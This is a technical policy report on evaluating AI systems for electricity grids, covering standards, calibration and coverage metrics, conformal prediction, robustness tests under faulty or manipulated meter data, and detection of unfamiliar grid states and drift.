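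The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, has started work specifically on AI in infrastructure. *Concept Note* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) announced in April that NIST would develop a profile on trustworthy AI in critical infrastructure. A profile applies NIST's general AI Risk Management Framework to a particular field. The framework is voluntary, so a grid company could ignore the profile unless a regulator or a contract required it.

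The note sensibly lists the sector's needs as deterministic behaviour (the same input always gives the same output), graceful degradation (performance declines gradually as conditions worsen) and fail-safe operation. One of its examples is a plant-monitoring system that checks for conditions outside its "verified regions of validity", which is close to what a grid company would call leaving the operating domain. Another is a system that predicts grid or plant stability and has verifiable performance guarantees.

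Sheh and Stanley also promise "practical, actionable, and measurable steps" for organisations, but the note contains no metric, test method or pass mark for a model. A measurable requirement for graceful degradation might be that a forecasting model's average error rises from 2% to no more than 3% when a tenth of its weather data is missing. NIST could reasonably leave such figures to each sector, because the profile is meant to serve all critical infrastructure and the note was an invitation to contribute rather than a draft.

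### What the international standards cover

Two international standards often come up in discussions of trustworthy AI. Both are voluntary, and grid companies could use either today, but they cover very different things.

ISO/IEC 24029-2 describes how to use formal methods to assess the robustness of neural networks, a common type of learned model. Formal methods are mathematical proofs that cover every input within a chosen range, not just the inputs that someone tested. The properties the standard defines include stability, sensitivity and reachability.

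Suppose a neural network uses the temperature forecast to predict whether a line will overload. It is stable over a range of temperatures if its answer stays the same throughout that range. Sensitivity is how much an output can change when an input changes, for example whether an error of one degree could move a demand forecast by 50 megawatts or by 500. Reachability is whether the actions of a model that acts repeatedly, such as one that switches lines every five minutes, could ever lead to a forbidden state.

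These definitions are useful, but they do not provide a common performance measure, because the user chooses the range of inputs and decides how much change is tolerable. One vendor could prove its network stable for temperature errors of up to 0.1 degrees and another for errors of up to three degrees, and both could advertise a stable network. Stability also does not imply accuracy, since a network that always answers "no overload" is stable but misses every overload.

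ISO/IEC 42001 appeals to buyers because organisations can be certified against it. To be certified, an organisation needs a management system for AI, with policies, assigned responsibilities, risk assessments and regular reviews. The standard does not set goals for a forecasting model. The auditor examines how the organisation sets them and what it does when the model misses them. A vendor's certificate is therefore some evidence that the vendor will handle a fault properly, but not that its model suits a particular grid.

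Other relevant standards may be coming. Portail Qualité's overview lists 48 projects under development in the international AI committee alone. They include ISO/IEC 4213, on measuring performance in tasks such as regression (predicting a quantity, such as electricity demand), and a series on functional safety and AI.

### Should the law set minimum scores?

There are good reasons to keep numbers out of legislation. For example, a law banning demand forecasts with an average error above 3% would allow the model on the steady grid in the earlier comparison, which is only slightly better than copying last week's demand. It would ban the model on the volatile grid, which improves on copying far more. If the company using the banned model then had to go back to copying, the law would have made its grid less safe.

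A fixed number can also become outdated. The Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, before control rooms were testing language-model assistants, and the rules for electricity will not apply until the end of 2027. Any accuracy threshold set in 2021 would now be far too easy to meet for some tasks and irrelevant to others. Vendors would also design their systems around the number. If the law required 95% interval coverage, they could comply most easily by widening the intervals.

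Limits on failure rates, which are common in industrial safety, raise a further problem. Under IEC 61508, the main standard for safety-related electronics, the lowest safety level for equipment in continuous use allows fewer than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours. Showing this with 95% confidence from operating experience alone takes about 300,000 hours without a failure, or 34 years for a single installation:

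hours needed ≈ 3 / maximum failure rate = 3 / 0.00001 = 300,000

Makers of conventional equipment can shorten this by using the pooled records of many identical units and the known failure rates of parts. A learned model on one grid has few identical copies elsewhere, and retraining may make its earlier record less relevant.

The argument for minimum scores is that "appropriate" is a weak requirement when a vendor chooses the metric, decides what level is appropriate and checks its own compliance. Without a minimum, a regulator that wanted to reject a poor model would have to argue for the right level each time. Small grid companies without AI specialists would benefit most from a minimum.

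Laws can set numerical requirements even though grids differ, because the required number can vary with conditions. NERC's standard FAC-003 prescribes minimum distances between trees and high-voltage lines that depend on voltage and altitude. NERC chose specific distances over a requirement for an "appropriate" one after tree contacts helped cause the 2003 blackout, which cut off power to about 50 million people. The comparison with AI is imperfect because physics determines how far electricity can jump to a branch, while a vendor's update can change how an AI system behaves.

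A relative minimum would avoid most of the objections. A law or standard could require a demand forecaster to beat a simple method on the buyer's own grid, both over the whole year and during the hours of highest demand. The model on the steady grid would pass the yearly test with a skill score of 0.2, but if its error on the hottest evenings were 6% and the simple method's were 5%, its score for those hours would be −0.2 and it should fail. For a switching adviser, the rule could require a conventional physical simulation to confirm each recommended action before anyone carries it out. Neither rule requires legislators to guess what accuracy will be possible in 2030.

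These minimums would be low, and passing them would not show that a model was good enough for a particular control room. More dangerous uses should face stricter minimums. *Risk, reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* similarly argues that obligations should match the severity and uncertainty of the risk. On a grid, a model that disconnects customers automatically would face much stricter tests than one that forecasts next week's demand.

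The numbers probably belong in technical standards, which a committee can revise without a new law, although Europe's missed deadlines show that committees can be slow too. Standards bodies are also less open than parliaments. In November 2026, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) called for more openness in how the EU's AI standards are written. Openness would matter more if a committee decided how many overloads a model may miss, because the customers who would lose power have no seat on it by default.

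## Do the model's stated probabilities match what happens?

A legal limit on average error would not warn the control-room operator in the afternoon that the evening's forecast is less reliable than usual. Some models can give that warning, because they attach a probability to an event or a range to a forecast. A model might put the chance of an overload at 3%, or give a range that should contain the evening's demand 95% of the time. A grid company can check these figures against its own records.

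### Probabilities of an overload

A model is calibrated if events happen as often as its probabilities imply. Among all the days on which it puts the chance of an overload at 10%, about one in ten should have an overload:

frequency of overloads on days with stated probability p = p

One day can't show that a 10% forecast was wrong, because the forecast allows for both an overload and no overload. The company needs many forecasts, which it sorts into groups with similar probabilities. A reliability diagram shows each group's average stated probability along the bottom and the observed frequency of overloads up the side. For a calibrated model, the points lie close to the diagonal. A point above the diagonal means overloads were more common than the model predicted. *Empirical Assessment of Time-Series Foundation Models For Power System Forecasting Applications* (2026) uses a similar plot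 for forecasts of load, wind and solar output, where an S-shaped curve indicates overconfidence.

Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number, the average gap between stated and observed frequencies, weighted by the size of each group:

ECE = sum over groups of (forecasts in group / all forecasts) × |observed frequency − average stated probability|

Suppose a model forecasts the chance of an overload once a day for 1,000 days. On 900 days it gives 1%, and nine overloads follow, as expected. On the other 100 days it gives 3%, but the true risk is 10% and ten overloads follow. The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.07 = 0.007, or 0.7 percentage points. The error is this small even though the model understates the risk by 70% on the most dangerous days.

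How much this matters depends on what the control room does with the number. Suppose relieving the line costs €5,000 and always works, while an overload costs €100,000. Relief is then worthwhile whenever the expected loss from doing nothing is larger than its cost:

act if probability > cost of relief / cost of overload = 5,000 / 100,000 = 5%

When the model states a 3% risk of overload, the control room does nothing. Since the true risk is 10%, it accepts an expected loss of €10,000 to save the €5,000 cost of relieving the line. Over the 100 dangerous days, the company pays €1 million for ten overloads, when relieving the line every time would have cost €500,000.

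Other errors of the same size may cost less or nothing. If the model gave 10% when the true risk was 3%, the company would spend €5,000 to avoid an expected loss of €3,000. If it gave 17% when the true risk was 10%, the control room would act either way, so the error would cost nothing. Calibration therefore matters most around the threshold where the decision changes, and an ECE calculated over all forecasts does not take that threshold into account.

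Thresholds differ between companies. In *Forecast lead time and the timing of crew deployment*, Golkar, Alves de Oliveira and Alipour (2026) tested forecasts of US power outages for utilities that must decide before a storm whether to bring in extra repair crews. The forecasts were most valuable to a utility whose preparations cost about 2% of the loss they could prevent. Compared with relying on long-run averages, a forecast one day ahead saved that utility 38% of what perfect foresight would have saved, and a forecast five days ahead saved 30%.

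A useful model has to separate dangerous days from safe ones as well as be calibrated. In the example, 19 overloads occurred in 1,000 days, so a model that gave a probability of 1.9% every day would have an ECE of zero, but it would never prompt anyone to relieve the line.

### Ranges, and the hours when they fail

For a forecast with a range, the basic check is coverage, the figure that Vendor B advertised:

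coverage = outcomes inside their range / all outcomes

A company also needs to know how narrow the ranges are, a property called sharpness. The usual measure is the average width:

average width = sum of (upper end − lower end) / number of ranges

Vendor B's two possible products both had 95% coverage, but one's ranges were six times as wide as the other's. Among forecasts with the right coverage, the sharper one, meaning the one with narrower ranges, is better because it lets the company hold less reserve.

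Like ECE, coverage can hide a failure in the few hours that matter. Suppose a model gives 95% ranges for the load on a line over 10,000 quarter-hours (about 104 days), and the forecast load is near the line's limit in 200 of them.

| Quarter-hours | Number | Outcomes inside the range | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10,000 | 9,500 | 95% |
| Forecast near the line's limit | 200 | 120 | 60% |
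| All others | 9,800 | 9,380 | 95.7% |

The vendor can truthfully advertise 95% coverage even though coverage is only 60% when the line is nearly full, which is when the control room mostly needs the ranges. Fixing this completely would raise overall coverage by only 0.7 percentage points, so a buyer who looked only at the overall figure would hardly notice.

Cases have to be grouped by what the model forecast, not by what happened afterwards. Even if a model is well calibrated, load will exceed the predicted range in many of the quarter-hours when it turns out to be extremely high, so choosing those quarter-hours with hindsight makes any model look bad. Golkar and colleagues avoided this problem by grouping their outage forecasts according to predicted severity. Their 90% ranges covered 90% of outcomes in the tenth of cases predicted to be mildest and 75% in the tenth predicted to be most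 severe.

A company can also overestimate how much evidence it has. The 200 quarter-hours add up to 50 hours and might come from only a dozen evenings. One wrong weather forecast can put ten quarter-hours in a row outside their ranges, so 80 misses may amount to eight independent mistakes. *Conformal Coverage of Time Series* (2026) addresses this problem for hourly demand in New England, where even a full year of data can leave it unclear whether a departure from 90% coverage is miscalibration or chance.

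### Scores that combine calibration and sharpness

Grid companies often need a particular point in the range of possible outcomes. The 95th percentile, for example, is the level that demand should exceed only 5% of the time. Pinball loss scores such a forecast, where τ is the chosen level, here 0.95:

loss = τ × (actual − forecast), if the actual value is higher
loss = (1 − τ) × (forecast − actual), if it is lower

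The loss is 95 if demand is 100 megawatts above the forecast 95th percentile, and 5 if it is 100 megawatts below. Because of this 19-to-1 ratio, a model gets the lowest average loss by forecasting the level that demand actually exceeds 5% of the time.

The right level depends on costs, much as the 5% threshold did. Yao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Grid-Oriented Probabilistic Load Forecasting for AI Data Centers*, derive a rule for buying reserve to cover unexpected demand:

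level to cover = 1 − (cost of reserve / cost of a shortage)

If a kilowatt of reserve costs a tenth as much as a kilowatt of shortage, the company should cover the 90th percentile of the largest excess over the forecast. If the model's "90th percentile" is really the 75th, the company will run short 25% of the time instead of 10%.

Chattopadhyay, Oelhaf and colleagues (2026), in *Peak-Aware Short-Term Load Forecasting Across Distribution Grid Aggregation Levels*, found something similar for local networks in Britain and Switzerland. They used the 65th or 70th percentile as their working forecast instead of the median because it reduced errors when demand was high without losing much accuracy overall.

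The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) evaluates the whole forecast at once:

CRPS = ∫ (F(y) − 1{y ≥ actual})² dy

Here F(y) is the forecast probability that the outcome will be y or less. The other term is 0 when y is below the actual outcome and 1 otherwise, as in a perfect forecast. The CRPS is therefore the total squared gap between the forecast and a perfect one. It is in the same unit as the forecast, such as megawatts, and a lower score is better. If the forecast is a single value, the CRPS equals the absolute error.

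The CRPS is also approximately twice the average pinball loss over many evenly spaced quantile levels. *Foundation models for electricity price forecasting and battery arbitrage* (2026) warns that some studies leave out the factor of two and still call the result CRPS. Two vendors with equally good forecasts could therefore report scores of 60 and 120 megawatts.

These scores can reveal differences between models with similar average errors. Kok, van den Brom and colleagues (2026), in *A test and validation framework for grid data analytics*, compared two models, xgboost and gblinear, for forecasting congestion a day ahead. The researchers work at VSL, the Dutch national metrology institute, at TU Delft and at the grid company Alliander, which supplied 55 series of load measurements from five types of network point, including solar and wind parks, transformers and substations. The models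 had about the same average error relative to the range of loads at each point, but gblinear had the better CRPS. Kok and colleagues call the results "not yet definitive" and present them mainly to illustrate a broader test framework. The results are therefore a weak reason to choose gblinear, but they show that a buyer who asks only for the average error could miss a difference like this.

A larger German comparison, *Probabilistic Low-Voltage Peak Load Forecasting with Time Series Foundation Models* (Kaas, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026), found a much clearer difference. It tested nine models on 200 low-voltage feeders, the cables that each supply a few dozen homes and businesses. Three were foundation models, which developers train in advance on large collections of data so that they can forecast a new feeder without further training. The table gives each model's median result across the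 feeders.

| Model | Average error | Coverage of 90% ranges | Average width | Winkler score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-Bolt | 4.11 kW | 62% | 8.7 kW | 35.0 |
| TabPFN-TS | 4.14 kW | 93% | 18.9 kW | 23.1 |
| Chronos-2 | 3.84 kW | 90% | 16.3 kW | 22.2 |

Chronos-Bolt and TabPFN-TS have almost identical average errors, but Chronos-Bolt's ranges are far too narrow. The Winkler score, for which lower is better, combines width and misses:

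Winkler score = width + (2 / permitted share of misses) × distance outside the range

For a 90% range, each kilowatt by which the actual load falls outside the range counts against a model as much as 20 kilowatts of extra width, so Chronos-Bolt's narrow ranges do not make up for its misses. All nine models also had lower coverage during peaks. Some of that drop comes from hindsight, because Kaas and colleagues identified the peaks from the actual load.

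### Correcting the ranges with conformal prediction

A company that finds its ranges too narrow does not necessarily need a new model. Conformal prediction resizes ranges using the model's past errors. It needs only the forecasts and the outcomes, so a grid company can apply it to a vendor's product without knowing how the product works. The simplest version, split conformal prediction, has four steps for a 90% range:

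1. Set aside a calibration period that played no part in training the model.
2. Calculate the size of the forecast error for each hour in that period.
3. Sort the n errors from smallest to largest and pick the one in position 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up. With 999 hours, this is the 900th.
4. Add that error to each new forecast, and subtract it, to get the two ends of the range.

In the New England study, a year of calibration data gave a cutoff of about 549 megawatts. A forecast of 14,000 megawatts would therefore come with a range from 13,451 to 14,549.

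If the model already gives ranges, a variant called conformalized quantile regression adjusts them while preserving the differences in their widths. It measures how far each past outcome fell outside its range, counting distances as negative for outcomes inside, and finds the distance that 90% of cases did not exceed. It then moves both ends of every new range outwards by that distance, or inwards if it is negative.

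The method guarantees that the new outcome falls inside its range with a probability of at least 90% if the calibration hours and the new hour are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their order would make no statistical difference. This holds for any model and any distribution of errors. But the guarantee applies to the average over all hours, so coverage could still be only 60% when a line is near its limit. The guarantee also does not limit how wide the ranges are, and a poor model will have wide ones.

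*Enhanced Renewable Energy Forecasting using Context-Aware Conformal Prediction* (Moradi, Tanneau and colleagues, 2025) applied conformal prediction to day-ahead solar forecasts from a US national laboratory. For Texas as a whole, the original 90% ranges covered 77.5% of outcomes, and conformalized quantile regression raised this to 89.1%. For individual Texas solar sites, it raised coverage from 47.9% to 90.1%, but the average range grew from 21% of a site's capacity to 48%. A range that spans nearly half of a plant's capacity may not help much with a decision about that plant.

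Moradi and colleagues also tried giving more weight to past hours that resembled the hour ahead in season, time of day or weather. In MISO, the Midwestern system, one version made the ranges about 30% narrower than the standard correction did and still covered 92% of outcomes.

### When conditions change

Grid data are rarely exchangeable because demand changes with the seasons, customers install solar panels, and some years have more storms than others. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) describes the general problem that coverage falls below its target if difficult cases become more common than they were in the calibration data.

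This happened in the outage study by Golkar and colleagues. They calibrated their 90% ranges on 2023 and tested them on 2024, the year of hurricanes Beryl, Helene and Milton. The 2024 data contained about four times as many tropical cyclone outage cases, 1,783 against 448. Overall coverage was 86.1%, close to the 90% target, but coverage for tropical cyclones was only 47.6%. A utility that relied on the ranges would have been badly overconfident during the hurricanes.

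Calibrating each type of storm separately raised coverage for tropical cyclones to 79.2% and made the ranges 11% wider on average. A utility could not have done this at the time, because the storm types came from reports compiled after the event. Golkar and colleagues also tried adding the model's training year to the calibration data, but this lowered overall coverage to 79.1%. A model's errors are unusually small on data it has already learned from, so including them made the ranges too narrow.

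One way to adapt conformal prediction to changing conditions is to give recent errors more weight. *Conformal Prediction for Distribution-to-Distribution Regression* (2026) explains that this approximately preserves coverage if conditions drift slowly, though coverage may fall short by an amount that depends on how fast they drift. Another way is to calibrate separately for each state of the network, as *Probabilistic Forecasting of Electric Vehicle Charging in a Time-varying Hierarchical Infrastructure* (2026) does for charging points that are switched on or off.

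Adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès introduced in 2021, uses feedback instead. It changes the permitted share of misses after every outcome:

new setting = old setting + γ × (0.10 − miss)

Here "miss" is 1 if the outcome fell outside the range and 0 if it fell inside, and γ controls how fast the setting adjusts. With γ = 0.01, each miss lowers the setting by 0.009, which widens the next range, and each success raises it by 0.001. These changes balance when 10% of outcomes are misses. Over a long period the method therefore approaches 90% coverage even if conditions change, but the misses can still cluster. For example, nine misses in a row during a storm, followed by 81 successes in calm weeks, would average 90% coverage.

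The results on grid data are mixed. Yao and colleagues forecast the power use of a research cluster with 448 AI chips, where activity had risen sharply in the middle of the year. One model had learned mostly from the quieter months, and its 90% ranges for the next 24 hours covered only 63.4% of outcomes. A correction based on errors at similar levels of activity over the previous 14 days raised this to 87.3%. A second model, which took the previous day's activity into account, reached 87.6% without any correction. Correcting it widened its ranges by 16% for almost no gain in coverage. The cluster used only 31 kilowatts on average in 2021, so these figures may not apply to a data centre thousands of times larger.

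Adaptive methods can also do worse than simpler ones. At the Texas solar sites, Moradi and colleagues got 72.8% coverage from adaptive conformal inference, compared with 90.1% from the standard correction. *Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms* (2026) compares six adaptive methods on electricity demand in New South Wales. All six had coverage between 92.7% and 95%, but one had an infinite average width because it sometimes gave a range with no limits, which a control room can't use even though it always contains the actual demand.

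### Many lines and hours at once

Ranges that are right for each line separately can still be wrong for the grid, because a control room needs all lines to stay within limits at the same time. In *Conformal Margins for Electrical Transmission Capacity Under Fixed Balancing Policies*, Balaraman, Srinivasan and Sundar (2026) simulated a network with 120 lines and transformers and gave each a safety margin meant to hold 90% of the time. The margins held in 85.7% of cases on average, but all of them held together in only 5.3%. Calibrating them jointly raised this to 87.1%, but the joint margins were so wide that they could leave no workable schedule for the power stations.

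The separate margins were good enough for preventing overloads. When Balaraman and colleagues used them to adjust the schedule, only one of 132 test cases had an overload, and operating costs rose by 1.46% on average. A line can exceed its margin without overloading if it has spare capacity. All the test cases came from midsummer hours with high solar output, and the study did not cover changing conditions.

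Coverage can therefore be a stricter target than safety requires. *Decision-calibrated prediction sets for robust power system operations* (Stratigakos, Wen and colleagues, 2026) instead adjusts the size of the ranges until the resulting schedule breaks the grid's limits no more often than permitted. On two simulated networks, this generally met the reliability targets more closely and at lower cost than calibrating for coverage. This approach is probably closer to what a grid company wants, but the result depends on the company's network and scheduling rules, so it is harder to compare between grids.

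Forecast errors in consecutive hours cause a similar problem, since a forecast that is too low at six o'clock is usually too low at seven. When Yao and colleagues ignored this link, their simulated demand fluctuated unrealistically. The reserve calculated from it was too large, so shortages occurred 3.3% of the time instead of the target of 10%. Including the link reduced the cost of reserves and shortages by between 7.4% and 10.6%.

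### Recommended actions and language-model answers

A demand forecast predicts a quantity that the company will measure the next day. The meaning of a switching adviser's "90% confidence" is much less clear. It could be the chance that the action will prevent the overload, the chance that no better action exists, or the chance that an experienced operator would choose the same one. It could also be an internal score that ranks the options and was never meant as a probability. The company can't check the figure until the vendor says which event it describes.

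Even then, the answer may remain unknown, because nobody sees what would have happened if the operator had decided differently. Kok and colleagues point out that congestion forecasts can have the same problem. When staff relieve a line in time, the overload never appears in the records, and a model trained on those records may learn never to predict one. Kok and colleagues recommend estimating what the load would have been without the intervention.

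A simulator can settle some of these questions for switching advice. Suppose the vendor defines confidence as the probability that every line will stay within its limits for the next hour, even after the loss of any single component. The company can simulate a few thousand recommendations and draw an ordinary reliability diagram, though the diagram will be only as realistic as the simulator. If confidence instead means the probability that no better action exists, it is much harder to check, because the connections at just two ten-connection substations can be grouped in 262,144 ways.

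CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation* describes an EU project on decision support for grids, railways and air traffic. The project has worked on conformal prediction and other ways to estimate uncertainty, but the description reports no coverage figures.

What counts as a correct answer from a language-model assistant is often unclear. A summary of an outage request might contain nine accurate statements but omit the one conflict that matters, and "95% confident" does not show whether the figure covers omissions. The figure can come from the probabilities the model calculates for each next word, but these partly measure how predictable the wording is, and a correct answer can be worded in many ways. The assistant can also write that it is 95% sure, but it generates that statement in the same way as the rest of the answer. Neither figure necessarily matches how often the assistant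 is right.

The check becomes feasible if the company narrows the question. An assistant could give the probability that a request to take a line out of service conflicts with another planned outage, and reviewers could record whether it does. A system like Genie, which handles more than 500 requests a night, would produce over 180,000 such cases a year. If one request in a thousand had a dangerous conflict, about 180 of those cases would test whether the assistant recognizes the conflicts that matter most. The reviewers would need to judge each request before seeing the assistant's answer, because otherwise they might overlook the same conflicts it missed and record its mistakes as correct.

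## Does the model hold up when its inputs are wrong, manipulated or unfamiliar?

Calibration checks use a company's records, which mostly cover ordinary conditions. The meters work, nobody tampers with the data, and the grid is much as it was when the developers trained the model. A robust model keeps performing when one of these conditions no longer holds.

Suppose a switching adviser depends on the reading from a line that is carrying 900 megawatts. Four different problems could mislead it:

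- Faulty measurement: the meter fails and sends a zero.
- Deliberate manipulation: an intruder changes the reading to 820 megawatts, which hides an overload.
- Unfamiliar grid state: the reading is correct, but two nearby lines are out of service together, which never happened in the training data.
- Slow drift: the reading is correct and the day is ordinary, but new solar farms have gradually changed how power flows through the area.

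Better input data would correct the errors from the failed meter and the altered reading. With the double outage and the new solar farms, the data are already right, but the model wasn't trained on those grid conditions. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) counts all of these problems under robustness, along with delayed data and failing software tools. A single robustness score therefore means little unless the vendor says which problems it tested.

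### Disturbing only what the model sees

The most detailed proposal for testing switching advisers comes from INESC TEC, a research institute in Porto. In *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents*, Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos (2025) ran a model in the Grid2Op simulator with correct inputs and again with disturbed ones. The disturbance changes only the data the model receives, not the simulated grid, so if the grid does worse, the cause is the model's response to false data.

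The tests used three kinds of disturbance. The first imitates failing meters by setting random readings to zero or multiplying them by a random factor, for 30 minutes on average. The second makes changes of up to 10% at every step to steer the model away from the action it would otherwise take. The third uses a program that learns when a disturbance would do the most damage.

Most of the robustness measures are simple. Here R is the reward, the simulator's score for a five-minute step, and a is the model's action. A prime (′) marks the disturbed run:

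lost reward = ΣR − ΣR′
share of changed decisions = steps in which a′ differs from a / all steps
steps survived = steps before the grid fails
reward per action = ΣR / steps in which the model acts

Another measure gives the similarity of two actions, from 0 to 1:

similarity = (C + V) / 2

C is the overlap between the individual changes the actions make, and V is the overlap between the substations they affect. Each is the average of two shares, one for each action. Suppose one action reconnects four lines at a substation, the other reconnects two lines there, and one reconnection is the same in both. Then C is (1/4 + 1/2) / 2 = 0.375, V is 1, and the similarity is 0.69.

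Tjhay and colleagues use the definitions of stability and reachability in ISO/IEC 24029-2. They link changed decisions and similarity to stability, and steps survived to reachability, but they test both properties by simulation instead of proving them.

Resilience is about recovery. Its main measure is the area between the two reward curves from the moment the disturbance begins:

area = ∫ (R′ − R) dt

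They also measure how long performance keeps falling, how long it takes to recover, and how closely the grid's state returns to what it would have been.

The case study used a small standard test grid with 14 buses, the points where lines, generators and customers connect. The results are averages over 35 runs of up to 8,064 steps, or 28 days. The table shows some of these averages and gives the size of the area as published.

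| Disturbance | Changed decisions per 1,000 steps | Similarity of changed actions | Area per 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, 20% chance per step | 6.1 | 0.005 | 47.4 |
| Random, 40% chance per step | 14.8 | 0.005 | 145.9 |
| Random, 60% chance per step | 19.3 | 0.005 | 55.1 |
| Random, 100% chance per step | 33.7 | 0.004 | 78.0 |
| Small changes at every step | 1.7 | 0.240 | 9.8 |
| Learned timing | 53.4 | 0.025 | 109.3 |

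Total reward and the number of steps survived mostly stayed above 90% of their normal levels under the random disturbances and the small changes. Both fell below 30% of normal under the learned disturbance.

The study also measured how often an error in a particular reading changed the model's decision. The model was especially sensitive to errors in several line flows and in the demand at one substation. This may be the most useful result for a grid company, because it shows which meters to duplicate or protect first.

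### What these measures miss

A changed decision may be harmless, since two different switching actions can relieve the same line equally well. The similarity score does not separate harmless changes from harmful ones. When random disturbances changed an action, the new one had almost nothing in common with the original, yet the grid usually survived. Under the learned disturbance, the new actions were about five times as similar to the originals, but the grid failed early.

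The score can also be high for opposite actions. If one action connects a line to the first busbar and another connects it to the second, the formula counts half a match for the change and a full match for the substation, for a score of 0.75. A more informative test would simulate both actions and count only the changed decisions that overload a line or break the N-1 rule.

Reward has a different weakness, because it depends on what the simulator's designers chose to reward. A 10% loss of reward could mean slightly more heavily loaded lines all month or one blackout near the end. If the simulator rewards spare capacity, a model designed to minimise redispatch costs may score poorly even when it succeeds. Reward per action can even improve under manipulation. It rose above 120% of normal under the small changes, probably because the model acted less often.

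The resilience results are the hardest to interpret. The area was almost three times as large with a 40% chance of random disturbance as with a 60% chance, and larger than under the learned disturbance that caused the grid to fail. The learned disturbance also caused the fewest drops in performance per 1,000 steps. One likely reason is that a run ends when the grid fails, so later losses are not counted. With only 35 runs, some of the difference may also be due to chance. A company should therefore read recovery figures only alongside the number of runs that ended in failure.

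The recovery times are also too long to be useful for judging an AI adviser. Reward typically fell for 35 to 40 hours and took another 33 to 44 hours to recover. On a real grid, a control-room operator would have stepped in long before that.

Tjhay and colleagues do not set pass marks but propose to develop them with the people who would use the models. The EU project behind their study has since defined 62 indicators and 12 test scenarios for grids, railways and air traffic, according to CORDIS.

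### Manipulated readings have to obey physics

Much of the concern about manipulated inputs comes from image recognition, where changes too small for a person to notice can make a model misidentify a picture. Unlike pixels, which can be changed independently, a grid's readings depend on each other. If 300 megawatts flow into a substation and 200 leave on one line, the other connections must carry the remaining 100. *Vulnerability of Machine Learning Approaches Applied in IoT-based Smart Grid* (2023), a review, explains that manipulated grid data must respect these physical laws and the equipment's limits.

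Control rooms already use these relationships to find bad data. State estimation software calculates the grid state that best fits all the readings and then adds up the remaining disagreements:

J = Σ ((reading − value implied by the estimated state) / typical meter error)²

If J is too large, the software reports bad data. This catches many faulty meters as well as crude manipulation.

Zografopoulos, Largman and colleagues (2026) report in *Technical Report on Resilient and Secure Large-Scale Energy Internet Systems* that a standard attack on image-recognition models seldom fools a model that looks for false grid data. The existing data check catches the attack's changes to the data before they are large enough to succeed often. *Benchmarking Quantum Machine Learning for Power-System Attack Detection* (2026) found that on simulated grids the check flagged every set of readings altered without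 regard to physics, whatever the size of the change.

Physics limits these attacks but does not rule them out. Zografopoulos and colleagues report that adapted attacks can evade both the model and the data check, though better-disguised attacks tend to have less physical effect. In *Benchmarking Quantum Machine Learning for Power-System Attack Detection*, manipulated data that was consistent with physics and fooled one type of model often failed to fool another, but models remained fragile when the attacker knew the model.

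This affects how to read the INESC TEC results. Tjhay and colleagues capped the deliberate small changes at 10% because earlier work suggested that state estimation can't detect changes up to that size. The newer findings suggest that it often can if the changes ignore physics. But the check protects only data that pass through it, and someone could alter the data between the state estimator and the adviser. A fair test would report results both with and without the company's own data checks. (Tampering with the model's files is a separate problem, which belongs to update integrity.)

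Defences also need repeated testing. Zografopoulos and colleagues point out that an attacker can study a fixed defence for a long time, and they favour regularly changing the detection models or some grid settings. Each change could also alter how the model handles accidental errors in the data.

### Grid states the model has never seen

To test a model on unfamiliar states, developers have to keep some states out of its training data. For models that choose switching actions, *Graph Neural Networks for Transmission Grid Topology Control* (2025) used training data from the complete grid and from versions with one of six lines out of service, and kept a separate set of configurations to test how well the models generalise. A test based on a random split of the data would be much easier to pass, because the same outages would appear in both the training and test sets.

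The results of stricter tests vary widely. *Loop-OPF* (2026) compared models that choose how much each power station should produce. The training data covered 22 line outages and 22 generator outages, and the test used seven new ones of each kind. Two models had errors between 1.7% and 56%, depending on the network, even though they received the new grid layout as an input. A third, which used information from a conventional solver, had errors of at most 0.85%.

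Moving to a different grid is harder still. *Toward Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Neural AC Power Flow* (2026) trained models on grids with 30, 57 and 118 buses and tested them on one with 500. Training on several grids did not close the performance gap, and randomly removing lines and generators during training made performance worse. The study measured how badly the predicted flows violated the power balance at each bus. It reported both the average violation and the largest, which an average can hide.

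A test on an unfamiliar grid is more useful if it reports how unfamiliar the grid is. *Evaluating Physics-Informed Graph Neural Networks for Robust Power Flow Prediction* (2025) held out each of ten local networks in turn, trained models on the other nine, and measured how much the held-out network's structure differed from the rest. The models had their worst median performance on the network that differed most, a rural one. If vendors published this measure for each test, a buyer could tell whether its own grid was closer to the easy tests or the hard ones.

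### Recognising unfamiliar inputs and slow drift

A model can't learn every possible grid state, so it should at least warn the control room when it is outside its operating domain. Al-Refai and colleagues describe the approach of a safety standard for road vehicles, which is to define the domain, detect when the system has left it, and switch to a safe fallback.

One common way to detect this is to train several copies of a model with different random starting points. They tend to agree on familiar inputs, where the data forced them towards similar answers, and to disagree elsewhere:

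uncertainty = average squared distance of the copies' answers from their mean

*Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* (2026) used a similar measure of model uncertainty on a distribution network. Higher uncertainty went with a larger decline in performance. This makes the score useful, because an unfamiliar input matters only if the model handles it badly. The raw scores weren't comparable between models, so the study converted them to percentiles within each model. For the same reason, a company could not simply copy another company's alarm threshold.

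False alarms are another difficulty. A model that runs every five minutes makes 105,120 assessments a year. Suppose 100 of them are of unfamiliar states, and the detector catches 90% of these with a false alarm rate of 1%. The control room would get 90 correct warnings and about 1,050 false ones. Operators might soon ignore them all, so a vendor should state the expected number of false alarms a year along with the detection rate. A detector based on disagreement between copies of the model can also miss cases in which every copy makes the same mistake.

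Slow drift is harder to notice because no single day looks strange. Imagine that growing rooftop solar makes a model overestimate demand by another 15 megawatts each month. If its typical error is 200 megawatts, nobody will notice the first month's change, but after a year the forecasts will be 180 megawatts too high on average. A detector that always compares this month with last month may never raise an alarm. The comparison needs a fixed reference:

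drift = average signed error over the past 30 days − average signed error in the acceptance test

The signs of the errors matter because random errors in both directions mostly cancel, while a steady bias remains. The acceptance test should cover the same season, or the company may mistake the effects of winter for drift.

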